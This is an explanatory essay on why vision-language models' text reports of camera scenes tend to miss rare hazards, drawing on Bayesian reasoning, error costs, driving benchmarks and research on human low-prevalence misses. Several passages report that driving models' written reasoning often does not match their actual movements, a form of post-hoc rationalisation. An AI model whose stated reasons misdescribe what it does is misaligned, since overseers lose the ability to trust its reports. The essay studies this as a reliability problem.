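# Why AI scene reports go wrong in rare and hazardous situations

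## How a camera image becomes a sentence, and the argument about rare hazards

Many camera-based AI systems now also produce text about what the camera shows. Driving software can display "slowing for the pedestrian" on an operator's screen, and surveillance and workplace-safety systems can write short accounts of footage for a guard or site manager. Here, a report is any sentence or short answer that a model generates about its camera input. People use reports to supervise systems whose inner workings they cannot follow. One worry is that reports tend to describe what is typical of a scene, and so go wrong most often when something unusual and dangerous happens.

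In an invented example, a car has broken down in a live lane and stands still with its lights off. An automated vehicle approaches from behind at 50 km/h, and its remote operator receives the text "following the vehicle ahead". The text correctly reports a vehicle ahead, but "following" wrongly implies that it is moving, so the operator has no reason to step in. The word would usually be correct, because a car ahead in a live lane is nearly always moving. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation by inserting a stationary car into real driving scenes. The written reasoning of two driving models described the car as stationary in only 33% and 24% of cases.

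### From pixels to words

Reports usually come from a vision-language model, a model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Most such models have three parts, and Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, offer an unusually clean example, because they added vision to language models that had none. An image encoder of about 400 million parameters turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, an embedding. A small projector of 50 million parameters converts each of those lists into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model, in one case the 743-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, then takes the converted patches and the question as a single sequence, as if the patches were words too. In symbols, the probability of an answer *a* is

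p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

where x is the image, q the question, E the encoder, P the projector, emb(q) the embedded words of the question and f the language model. Lee and colleagues trained only P. The language model kept the weights it already had from training on text.

It then writes the report one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), choosing each based on the image, the question and the words already written. Nothing in this procedure forces the model to use the image. Training rewards the correct next text token, and the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model never has to predict the visual tokens. When the surrounding text already makes the right word likely, a model can do well without the picture. Lee and colleagues measured how well by running the same questions without the images. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions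 about images, GLM-5.2 scored 56.8% with the pictures and 42.3% without them, where guessing would give 12.2%.

Expectations can influence the description at several points along this route, starting with the projector. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) describes how the projector can drop visual details or blur distinct features together. The language model then has only its expectations to fill in what is missing. Even the details that reach the language model may be obscured by patterns from text. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that objects became easier to read out of the visual tokens, at every layer of the language model, after the researchers removed the dominant directions of text from those tokens.

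Correct visual information can reach the language model and still not determine its answer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used pictures such as an ostrich with three legs and trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the leg count from the language model's internal state at each layer. Among cases where the model's final answer was the familiar count, a probe at some middle layer had favoured the correct count in 49.8% for a smaller model and 62.5% for a larger one, before the late layers shifted to the familiar count. These results show that the correct count could be read from the model's internal state, but not that the model was going to use it.

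The last place errors can enter is the sentence itself, because each word the model writes becomes context for the next. *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's next-word probabilities with and without the image at each step of a caption. The difference dropped sharply after roughly the first fifth of the text, and the rate of invented objects in the rest was about ten times as high. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) reports the same drift: 4.12% of the objects mentioned in a caption's first claim were not in the picture, compared with 17.92% from the fourth claim on. Both papers measured LLaVA-1.5, a model several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The mechanism remains in any model that writes word by word, though it matters less for a four-word status line than for a long reasoning trace,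 the text that some models write before they give an answer or a planned movement.

### Two kinds of prior

A model's prior is what it expects before it weighs the evidence in a particular image. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the grounded answer, which the image supports, from the prior answer, which a learned regularity favours. For the broken-down car, the grounded answer is "stationary" and the prior answer is "moving". A prior-driven report gives the prior answer even though the image shows something else.

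Some priors come from text. *Residual Decoding* (2026) defines the language prior as P(y | x), the probability of an output y given the text x and no image at all. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, turn this into a score. Their example is the sentence "Some women are playing __ on the beach", with a picture in which the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. From the text alone the model fills in "volleyball". The score is

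p_ling = P(volleyball) / (P(volleyball) + P(soccer))

with both probabilities taken from the text-only model. If it gave volleyball 0.6 and soccer 0.1 (made-up figures), the score would be about 0.86; a value of 0.5 would mean no preference either way.

Other priors take effect only when the picture triggers them. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested models on counterfactual images, which change one usual fact about a familiar subject, for instance by giving a rabbit four ears. They suspected that the subject's name in the question might be prompting the usual count, but replacing words like "parrot" with "animal" hardly changed accuracy. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which made the animal harder to recognise, raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 percentage points on average. That gain is small, though a visible leg or feather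 is often enough to identify the animal. Together, the two results suggest that the expected answer comes at least partly from recognising the subject. Wang and colleagues extend the idea from objects to common poses and layouts. The stalled car fits that description because, in a single frame, the rear of a car centred in the lane at an ordinary distance looks like moving traffic.

A test that removes the image measures the text prior but not the recognition prior, because nothing is left to recognise. Neutral wording also fails to address the recognition prior. Asking "what is in front?" instead of "which vehicle is the car following?" may weaken an expectation that comes from the question, but the rear of the vehicle ahead still looks the same.

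### Words added to a system that did not need them

Vision-language models are built to produce text, while other systems have text output added to them. A world model is trained to predict how a scene will continue, often from video and without any text. A driving or robot action model, which researchers call a vision-language-action model, turns camera input into movements and sometimes writes out its reasoning first.

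The encoder is again often connected to the language model by a projector. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained a video encoder without any language, then connected it to a language model by projecting its outputs into the space of word embeddings and training on up to 88.5 million images and videos paired with text. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested what information gets through such a connection, using 540 questions about whether one copy of a clip played faster than another, slower, or at the same speed. A simple classifier recovered the right answer 86.7% of the time from the encoder's features and 83.5% of the time from the projector's output. The model's answers in words were right 33.7% of the time, while guessing would score 33.3%.

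Kim and colleagues attribute this to the training text. Captions mention only a few things about a clip, rarely its speed, so a model can learn to write good captions without using speed information. Their results with added training examples support this explanation. They reversed, mirrored or re-timed clips to make examples that could be answered correctly only by detecting the change. When these examples made up about 6% of the training data, the model, with the same encoder, answered correctly in words 92.8% of the time. Whether a car is moving is the same kind of information. It can be present in the encoder but missing from the sentence, and suitable training can get it into the sentence.

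Action models vary more in design. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the general form as a = H(F(x)), where a vision-language backbone F processes the inputs x and an action head H turns the result into a movement a. In some designs, the language output serves as the action head and gives the path as text or coded tokens. In others, a separate component calculates, selects or generates the path from the backbone's internal state. In still others, the vision-language model only passes guidance to an independent planner. Driving does not always require text. *DRIFT* (2026) presents a driving model whose language part can be switched off, and notes that an earlier system, SimLingo, drove just as well in its version without language. According to *DRIFT*, the text is still grounded because the language part and the planner read the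 same features. The speed experiment is a reason for caution about that inference, because the features there contained the answer but the sentence was still no more accurate than chance.

The text can therefore fail to match the movement for several reasons. If a separate head produces the path, the text may be a plausible story that had no part in producing it, a risk that the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls post-hoc rationalisation. Training data can cause the same mismatch because, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026), developers typically write the reasoning labels afterwards instead of deriving them from whatever determined the motion. Even when the path formally depends on the text, the dependence can be slight. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026)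 rewrote the reasoning of four driving models so that it called for a different manoeuvre. Alpamayo-1.5 was the most consistently sensitive to these edits, but even the strongest edit moved its path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. When its unedited text called for a move to the left or right, the path went to that side in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance.

Another model in the same study, AutoVLA, moved in the direction it had announced in 187 of 202 scenes. Yet deleting its reasoning changed its path more than reversing the reasoning's meaning did, so this agreement doesn't prove that the words control the movement. In the reports' favour, Manalu and colleagues also found that after they erased an object a model had named as its reason, the new text no longer mentioned it. This shows that the text responds to the image, but erasing an obstacle tends to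 make a road look more ordinary. The harder test is whether the text mentions an obstacle that should not be there.

In the case of the stalled car, the operator therefore cannot infer from the sentence whether the vehicle will brake, or the reverse. The vehicle might stop in time while the caption reads "following the vehicle ahead", or it might hit the car even though the caption reports that the car is stationary.

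### The argument in four premises

Developers added language to driving models largely because they hoped the models would behave better in rare situations. According to Theodoridis and colleagues, the main motivation was to inherit the broad knowledge of vision-language models, so that a vehicle could cope with scenes its driving data seldom contained. But the argument about rare hazards implies that the models' reports are more likely to go wrong in such situations. In this argument, a scene is atypical if it differs from what usually accompanies the things shown, whether or not it is dangerous, and hazardous if it is likely to cause harm unless someone or something reacts.

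1. When image and expectation conflict, reports lean toward the expectation.
2. Such conflicts arise mainly in atypical scenes.
3. Hazardous situations are atypical more often than ordinary ones are.
4. Overseers need the reports most in hazardous situations.

Therefore the reports fail most where they matter most.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that prior-driven errors are concentrated in hazardous scenes, and premise 4 is the reason that would be bad. The premises don't specify the probabilities that determine how strongly the errors are concentrated there. Each premise is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

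The lean toward expectation (premise 1) is the easiest premise to test. A paired test shows a model a normal scene and a matched altered one, then compares the answers or requires both to be right. *CounterCount* has 554 such pairs, and its scoring separates wrong answers that match the usual count from other wrong answers. The premise would be in doubt if models did equally well on both pictures, or if their mistakes on the altered one were scattered over many numbers. Scattered mistakes would suggest poor counting. Wang and colleagues control for poor counting by using the same task with abstract shapes, about which nobody has expectations. A lean toward alarm would also be evidence against the premise. It would show up as high recall (the share of real hazards or anomalies that are reported) with low specificity (the share of harmless scenes that are reported as harmless).

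Premise 2, that conflicts arise mainly in atypical scenes, is not quite true by definition. A model's expectations come from its training data, and normal scenes in the streets or factories where it works may contradict them. A scene can also lack a common object without being odd, such as a kitchen with no cup in view. In the caption studies of LLaVA-1.5, the model added things that were not there even though the studies used everyday photographs. To refute the premise, someone would have to show that most prior-driven errors in a long stretch of unselected footage came from ordinary scenes.

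Testing the link between hazard and atypicality (premise 3) requires incident records, with one group of people judging how dangerous each scene was and a separate group judging how unusual it looked. The premise would fail if most real collisions began in ordinary-looking scenes. Collections of strange hazards cannot settle the question. COOOL, a set of about 200 dashcam videos used in *Vision and Language* (Greer, Keskar and colleagues, 2026), contains deer, debris and people falling into the road because its makers looked for the unexpected. Researchers can also build the link into their measure of hazard. Greer and colleagues score each frame by how much better it matches a text such as "hazard on the road" than a text such as "normal driving scene", which works only to the extent that dangerous scenes look abnormal.

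Premise 4, that overseers need the reports most in hazardous situations, concerns people and their equipment, so tests of models cannot settle it. Logs could, if they showed when operators read the reports, what else was on the screen, and whether the text changed what they did. In *ReactBench-AD* the obstacle is between half a second and two seconds ahead, which leaves a remote operator little or no time to read a sentence and act on it. If operators in such moments rely on a separate collision alarm, or if companies use the reports mainly to review incidents afterwards, a wrong sentence does less harm at the moment of danger than the argument implies.

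## How a sound prior produces errors on rare events

A model can misreport a rare hazard even if its prior is accurate and it weighs the image correctly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how this happens. Write H for a hazardous scene, O for an ordinary one and x for the image. In odds form the rule is

P(H | x) / P(O | x) = [P(H) / P(O)] × [P(x | H) / P(x | O)]

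The left side is the odds of a hazard given the image. The prior odds, P(H) / P(O), depend only on how common hazards are. The last factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how many times more likely this image is in a hazardous scene than in an ordinary one.

Suppose a hazard occurs in 1 scene in 1,000, so the prior odds are 1 to 999, and the image is 200 times as likely with a hazard as without one. The odds of a hazard are then 200 to 999, a probability of about 17%. That is far above the original 0.1%, but an ordinary scene is still about five times as likely as a hazardous one. A model that reports the most likely scene will therefore write "nothing unusual".

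Suppose a certain dark shape on the road appears in 80% of hazardous scenes and 0.4% of ordinary ones, making it 200 times as common in hazardous scenes. In 100,000 scenes, 100 of them hazardous, the shape appears in 80 hazardous scenes and about 400 ordinary ones. A reporter with no further evidence will be right most often if it reports "nothing unusual" for all 480, but it will miss the hazard in 80 of them.

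### What a miss costs

Naming the likeliest scene keeps the number of errors as low as possible, which is a sensible aim only if all errors are equally bad. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, set out the rule for cases where they are not. Let p be the probability of a hazard, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × c_FN. The two are equal at

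p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

and above that threshold the alarm is the cheaper choice. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, p* is 1/101, or about 1%, so a reporter should mention a hazard with a probability of 17%. The factor of 100 is only an illustration, but the conclusion does not hang on it: at 17%, the alarm is cheaper whenever a miss is more than five times as bad as a false alarm.

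A reporter that always names the most likely scene in effect reports a hazard only when its probability exceeds 50%. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) shows that this threshold is best only when the two types of error are equally harmful. The choice of threshold makes a large difference for rare events. If the prior odds of a hazard are 1 to 999, it becomes the most likely scene only when the evidence from the image favours it by more than 999 to 1. But if missing the hazard is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, evidence of 10 to 1 is enough to justify a warning.

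### When the prior counts for too much

So far the reporter has applied Bayes' rule correctly. To describe one that does not, researchers add exponents to the rule, a device that Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, traces to a 1980 paper by Grether:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

When α and β both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. An α above 1 gives the prior too much weight. If α is 1.5, prior odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 31,600, and the same image, with a likelihood ratio of 200 to 1, raises the probability of a hazard to only about 0.6%. That is below the 1% threshold, so even a reporter that weighs the consequences of errors leaves the hazard out. In this example, any α above about 1.43 keeps the probability below the threshold.

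| Reporter | Probability of a hazard | Warns above | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likeliest scene | 17% | 50% | "nothing unusual" |
| Takes costs into account | 17% | 1% | "possible hazard" |
| Takes costs into account but overweights the prior | 0.6% | 1% | "nothing unusual" |

Underweighting the evidence can produce the same result as overweighting the prior. Leaving the prior's weight α at 1 and lowering the evidence's weight β to about 0.35 gives the same 0.6%. Shavit points out that when people revise their opinions too little, their behaviour alone does not show which weight is wrong. To find out, an experimenter has to change how common the hazard is and, separately, how clear the picture is. In the classic experiments on human judgment, including Kahneman and Tversky's prediction studies of 1973, people gave the prior too little weight, so one cannot assume that it is usually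 overweighted.

### Three faults behind the same sentence

An overseer who reads "nothing unusual" cannot tell whether the reporter named only the most likely scene, ignored the consequences of being wrong, or gave the prior too much weight, and each of these faults needs a different fix.

A reporter that names only the most likely scene leaves out information it has about the alternatives. It could instead write "probably an ordinary scene, with about one chance in six of an obstacle", so that the operator could weigh the consequences of each possible error. Some evidence suggests that models can do this when their instructions allow it. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2026) reports that vision-language models often gave confident answers about unclear or anomalous images because they followed the instruction to answer. Telling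 them to abstain when unsure made them almost perfectly reliable in several tests with natural photographs. It did not work for classifying galaxies, where the models lacked the specialist knowledge to recognise their own uncertainty. Street camera images are probably similar to the photographs, but images of an unusual industrial machine may present the same problem as the galaxies.

Ignoring how bad each error would be is a separate problem, because a model can estimate the probability correctly and be allowed to warn, yet still apply the wrong threshold. Yamin and colleagues tested this on six small language models. They used 200 text-only cases, such as a student who might drop out, and varied how bad each of the two errors would be. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Writing out the reasoning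 first cut this to 5–8% for three of the larger models, and Yamin and colleagues note that earlier studies found frontier models fairly consistent in this way. A harder problem to fix is that mentioning how bad the errors would be also changed the probabilities. When the models answered directly, their stated probabilities moved by 16 to 24 percentage points on the same evidence, even after allowing for random variation. An operator who adds "a miss is 100 times as bad" to the instructions may therefore alter the model's estimate as well as its threshold.

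The models also usually failed to notice when the costs were missing. Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text in half the cases and asked the models which costs they had. The untrained models got this right in 11–43% of cases when they answered directly. An instruction such as "describe what the camera shows" contains no costs, so a model that follows it has to get a threshold from somewhere else.

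Larger models can also represent the costs internally and fail to use them. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four models the records of 768 patients and asked whether each patient's risk of diabetes was high or low. They varied the stated cost of a miss from 20 times that of a false alarm to one twentieth of it. Simple classifiers could recover both the patient's risk and which error was costlier from the models' internal states. But the answers shifted consistently in the right direction as each cost rose in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording. These tests were again text-only and used models from 2024, so they show that the fault can occur but give little evidence of how common it is in current camera systems.

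For the overweighted prior there is a direct test on vision-language models, and it gives the argument about rare hazards only limited support. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four models a question, a picture and a text passage that contradicted the picture. They measured each model's preference between the two answers from the question alone, then with only the passage added, and then with only the picture added. From these they predicted its preference when it had everything:

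s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + β_π π_0

Here s is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers, e_T and e_V are the evidence from the passage and the picture, and π_0 is the prior log-odds from the question alone. Taking logarithms turns Bayes' multiplication into addition, so β_π corresponds to α above. β_π was close to 1 in three of the models, as Bayes' rule requires, and between 0.53 and 0.66 in Qwen3.5, so none of the four gave the prior too much weight.

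That result is evidence against the simple idea that a language model's expectations from the question override the picture. But it covers only the prior that comes from the question. The recognition prior, which the picture triggers, matters more for the stalled car, and the equation counts it as evidence from the picture. If a photograph of a three-legged ostrich triggers the answer "two legs", the method records the picture as strong evidence for two. Barua and colleagues also did not vary the priors independently of the evidence, and they name conflicts with a model's existing knowledge as what to test next.

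### Accuracy over 100,000 scenes

Ordinary accuracy scores can hide all of these faults. Suppose 100 of 100,000 scenes are hazardous, and one reporter correctly reports 99.5% of the ordinary scenes and 40% of the hazardous ones. It gets about 99,400 ordinary scenes and 40 hazardous scenes right, for an accuracy of 99.44%. A reporter that has no camera and always writes "ordinary" scores higher, at 99.9%, even though it misses every hazardous scene.

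If the camera-based reporter caught 90% of hazards instead of 40%, it would help road users greatly, but its accuracy would rise only to 99.49%. A developer who selected models by accuracy could easily miss the improvement, and would still prefer the reporter that detects nothing.

Weighting the errors by severity reverses the ranking. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the camera-based reporter's 60 misses and roughly 500 false alarms are as bad as 6,500 false alarms, while the other reporter's 100 misses are as bad as 10,000. The reporter without a camera would be the better choice only if a miss were less than 12.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

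Something similar has happened in tests of real models. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025), models had to say whether a target was present among 20 to 50 objects. Simpler vision-language models often answered "false" by default, so they scored well on displays without a target but missed targets in plain view. The researchers could see this because they scored the two kinds of display separately. A single overall score would have obscured the missed targets by including credit for default answers that happened to be correct.

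### Base rates are no excuse for ignoring clear evidence

Using base rates is still reasonable. In the worked example, a reporter that ignored the prior would take the 200-to-1 evidence to mean a 99.5% probability of a hazard, and would be wrong five times out of six. It is also reasonable to rely on other information when the picture is poor. Barua and colleagues found that a slight blur was enough to switch Qwen3.5 from the picture's answer to the passage's on images of documents, where the answer usually depends on fine print. A distant object seen through heavy rain is similarly hard to make out, and "nothing unusual" may be the best single guess a reporter can make.

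But a prior can outweigh only a limited amount of evidence. If the prior odds of a hazard are 1 to 999, an image that favours a hazard 999 to 1 makes the odds even. If the image favours it 100,000 to 1, as a sharp picture of a person lying in the road might, the probability of a hazard is about 99%, and base rates cannot justify reporting "nothing unusual". A reporter that names the most likely scene would still give that report only if α were above about 1.67 or if it had failed to use the image. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) measures this kind of override by counting how often models keep the answer they gave without seeing the picture.

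The broken-down car can fall into either category as the vehicle approaches. In a single frame it looks like moving traffic, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the model is right to rely on the prior. At 50 km/h the gap closes by about 14 metres every second, so within a second or two the frames together provide strong evidence that the car is stationary. If the model still writes "following the vehicle ahead" at that point, the base rate no longer justifies the error.

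The defence also assumes that the prior is right for the camera's location. If hazards occur in 1 scene in 100 at a particular road junction, evidence that favours a hazard by 200 to 1 raises the probability of a hazard to 67%. A model that used a prior of 1 in 1,000 at that junction would reason correctly from that prior, but it would calculate 17% and not report the hazard.

### People miss rare targets too

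People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the original experiments, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked untrained people to look for tools among overlapping objects that resembled an X-ray of luggage. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when 1 in 10 did, and 30% when 1 in 100 did. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016), a review of this work, explains that false alarms became rarer as misses became more frequent. This suggests that people demanded stronger evidence before they reported a target, much as a Bayesian reporter would when the prior odds fall. When targets were very common, the shift went the other way.

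Experts show the same pattern. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so that about 1% of all cases contained cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were positive, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory. The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap, but the results do show that much of the evidence was visible to people who had failed to report it.

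Evans and colleagues remark that caution about rare events is usually wise, but whether it was wise here depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless follow-up. The radiologists flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. Among 10,000 women, 1% of them with cancer, the stricter clinical standard would miss 18 more cancers and spare 693 healthy women a needless follow-up. It would be the better standard only if a missed cancer were less than about 39 times as bad as a needless follow-up. At the hospital's usual cancer rate of about 0.3%, that figure rises to about 130. These numbers are rough because the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant and the researchers had chosen the test cases to cover a range of difficulty.

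People can miss even very dangerous targets more often when those targets are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which drivers watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second. Even among the quarter of hazards that other drivers had rated most dangerous, people missed at least twice as large a share when hazards appeared in 4% of clips as when they appeared in 50%. For this group, though, the difference was statistically clear in only one of five experiments, the one in which participants learned after every clip whether they had been right. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less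 than 0.15% of the time.

One exception is *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, which found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. Bayes' rule would predict this result on an easy task, since very clear evidence outweighs any ordinary prior.

Some of the reasons people miss rare targets have no obvious counterpart in a vision-language model. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that many misses are hasty responses that people correct when given the chance. Kunar notes that several later experiments still found more misses when targets were rare, even after removing such slips, and that people searching for rare targets also make fewer eye movements before giving up. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses to drifting attention in *Low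 prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. A model doesn't get bored or press the wrong key, so the useful comparison is with the stricter standard of evidence people apply to rare targets.

Changing the question can remove the effect in people. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Taylor and colleagues that asked participants which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present. The effect disappeared, and when a target was present people often picked it. When Gillies and Kosovicheva then added a second step, asking whether the chosen item really was a target, the misses returned. People had enough evidence to pick out the target, but still missed it when they had to answer yes or no. A camera system could similarly be told to name the most hazardous-looking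 thing in view, however unlikely it is. But it would also name something in each of the 99,900 ordinary scenes, and somebody would have to decide which of those answers to act on.

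## Rare, atypical and hazardous situations are not the same

A sound prior leads to missed hazards whenever hazards are rare, whatever they look like. Premise 3 is the separate claim that hazardous scenes are atypical more often than ordinary scenes are. A scene can be rare but look ordinary, or be atypical but harmless. A bias toward the typical scene can hide a danger only if the danger is part of what makes the scene atypical.

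### Four kinds of scene

A dog with five legs is atypical but harmless. A model that relies on its prior instead of the image will report four legs, but this error hurts nobody. Pictures like this can show whether a model favors the typical answer, but not whether that tendency makes it miss hazards.

A worker on foot beside a moving excavator is in danger, but the sight is common on building sites. The prior favours "worker beside an excavator", so it doesn't make a model miss the worker and may even help it recognise one through dust. The model is more likely to give a report such as "excavation in progress", which is true but omits the danger. The prior could still distort a detail that matters for safety. If workers in the training images usually stand clear of the machine, a model may report a safe distance that the picture doesn't show.

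A stationary car in a moving lane is an ordinary object in an unusual state. In such cases, a model can identify the object correctly but miss the danger, because its prior leads it to report the object's usual state. The results of *ReactBench-AD* fit this pattern.

A missing guard rail on a raised platform is even harder to report, because the picture shows only a bare edge. A model may state that the rail is there or not mention a rail at all. Its expectation that such platforms have rails can lead it to describe one that isn't there, but it also needs that expectation to notice that the rail is missing.

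Premise 3 can be true even if most hazardous scenes look typical. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of hazardous scenes and 1% of harmless ones are atypical, and that a model misreports half of all atypical scenes and 2% of typical ones. It then misreports 16.4% of hazardous scenes and about 2.5% of harmless ones, so its errors are more than six times as frequent in hazardous scenes. An atypical appearance would still be a poor sign of hazard. If 100 of 100,000 scenes were hazardous, 30 atypical scenes would be hazardous and 999 would be harmless, so an overseer who treated every atypical scene as hazardous would be wrong in 97% of those cases.

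### How driving researchers choose rare scenes

Driving researchers call rare situations the long tail, but their collections are a poor guide to the real proportions because the selection rules mix rarity, oddity and danger in different ways. *Dash2Sim* (2026) defines long-tail scenarios as rare ones that determine whether a system is safe, and lists rare objects, road layouts, behaviours and environmental conditions. Yet its own test scenes are work zones, which it describes as frequent in routine driving.

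*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) selects some of its scenes by frequency alone. It ranks scene types by how common they are in nuScenes, an older driving dataset, and sets the cut-off at 80% of the total. Since 88% of scenes are in daytime, night driving counts as long-tail, and so do lane changes, whether or not anyone is at risk. *Tokenize the World into Object-level Knowledge to Address Long-tail Events* (2024) counts moving off again after a full stop as a long-tail event because it makes up only 0.28% of the nuScenes training samples. City drivers do this many times a day, but a model trained on the dataset will learn how often it happens there rather than on the road.

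The best figure for how often difficult scenes occur in real driving logs comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of driving for scenes in categories such as construction, cyclists, debris and vehicles cutting in. Their automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the total. To compare their scenes with those in other datasets, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each one for rarity. The scores can't be evidence that rare scenes are risky, because the scoring instructions defined rarity partly by risk.

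In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule, counting an unusual element only if it forces the vehicle to react. They cut driving logs into 30-second clips and had Gemini 3.1 Pro score more than 100,000 of them from 1 to 10. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them as valid long-tail scenes.

| Score | What the clip shows | Share of the 20,000 final clips |
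|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Normal driving | Excluded |
| 3–4 | Something mildly unusual that does not affect the vehicle | Excluded |
| 5–6 | Something unusual that makes the vehicle slow, yield or stop, without a near-conflict | 81.3% |
| 7–8 | Raised risk, for example strong braking or an evasive lane change | 18.3% |
| 9–10 | An imminent collision or a highly atypical hazard | 0.4% |

Even in a collection built to be difficult, only about 80 clips reach the top band. These shares are not natural frequencies, because the logs were filtered before scoring. The scoring rule also handles two kinds of scene poorly that are among the most important for premise 3. It leaves out harmless oddities by design, so the collection can't show how often an oddity is dangerous. It also lowers the score of a clip in which a critical object is visible but the vehicle doesn't respond, which is what happens when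 a vehicle overlooks a hazard. Gemini, the vision-language model used as the first filter, may also have mistaken some hazards for normal driving. The experts' 81.72% doesn't measure how often that happened, only how often Gemini was right when it picked a clip.

### Serious crashes in ordinary conditions

Crash statistics avoid this problem because nobody selects the crashes for being interesting. They record weather and light, though not whether the scene looked unusual. According to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, 31,630 of the 36,297 fatal crashes in 2024 (87%) happened in normal weather, and 14,578 (40%) happened in normal weather and daylight.

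The pattern also holds for crashes that injure people without killing them. On rural Texas roads, 93% of crashes with a suspected serious injury happened in clear or cloudy weather, according to the Texas Department of Transportation's *Weather Conditions for Crashes 2023*. Nationally, the Federal Highway Administration's *Road Weather Management Program* reports an average of just over 191,000 injury crashes a year in bad weather, equal to about 11% of the 1.7 million injury crashes in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*.

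So most serious crashes happen in ordinary conditions, but so does most driving. This does not refute premise 3, which requires unusual conditions to make up a larger share of crashes than of driving. Darkness probably does, since half of the fatal crashes in 2024 happened in the dark, although people do most of their driving by day.

Weather and light are also a poor guide to what happened on the road. If a car hits a child who runs out between parked cars on a sunny afternoon, that counts as a crash in normal conditions, though the event is very unusual for that road. In other cases, the danger isn't visible at first. About 30% of the people killed on US roads in 2023 died in crashes that involved an alcohol-impaired driver, whose car may look like any other until it leaves its lane. US roads averaged one fatal crash per 86 million miles driven that year, so fatal crashes are extremely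 rare, but many may begin in scenes that no camera system would flag as unusual.

### Danger and oddity as separate questions

If hazard and atypicality are different properties, a test should measure them separately. Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hazard or Anomaly?* with 610 generated images, of which 213 were safe, 113 only anomalous, 111 only hazardous and 173 both. They told six models to assign each label independently, calling a scene hazardous if normal interaction with something in it would realistically cause immediate harm, and anomalous if something visible clearly violated expectations.

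When the models reasoned step by step, they found 96–99% of the hazards, but only 60–73% of the scenes they called hazardous were. The test used equal numbers of images from each class, so half of the scenes were harmless, and the false-alarm rates can be calculated from these figures. Gemini 3 Flash called about 36% of the harmless scenes hazardous, and Ministral 14B, which had the highest rate, about 66%. Giving Gemini four worked examples instead of having it reason step by step cut its false alarms to about 19%, but the share of hazards it found fell from 96% to 88%. Even this version, the best in the study, got 23% of the labels wrong when both labels counted.

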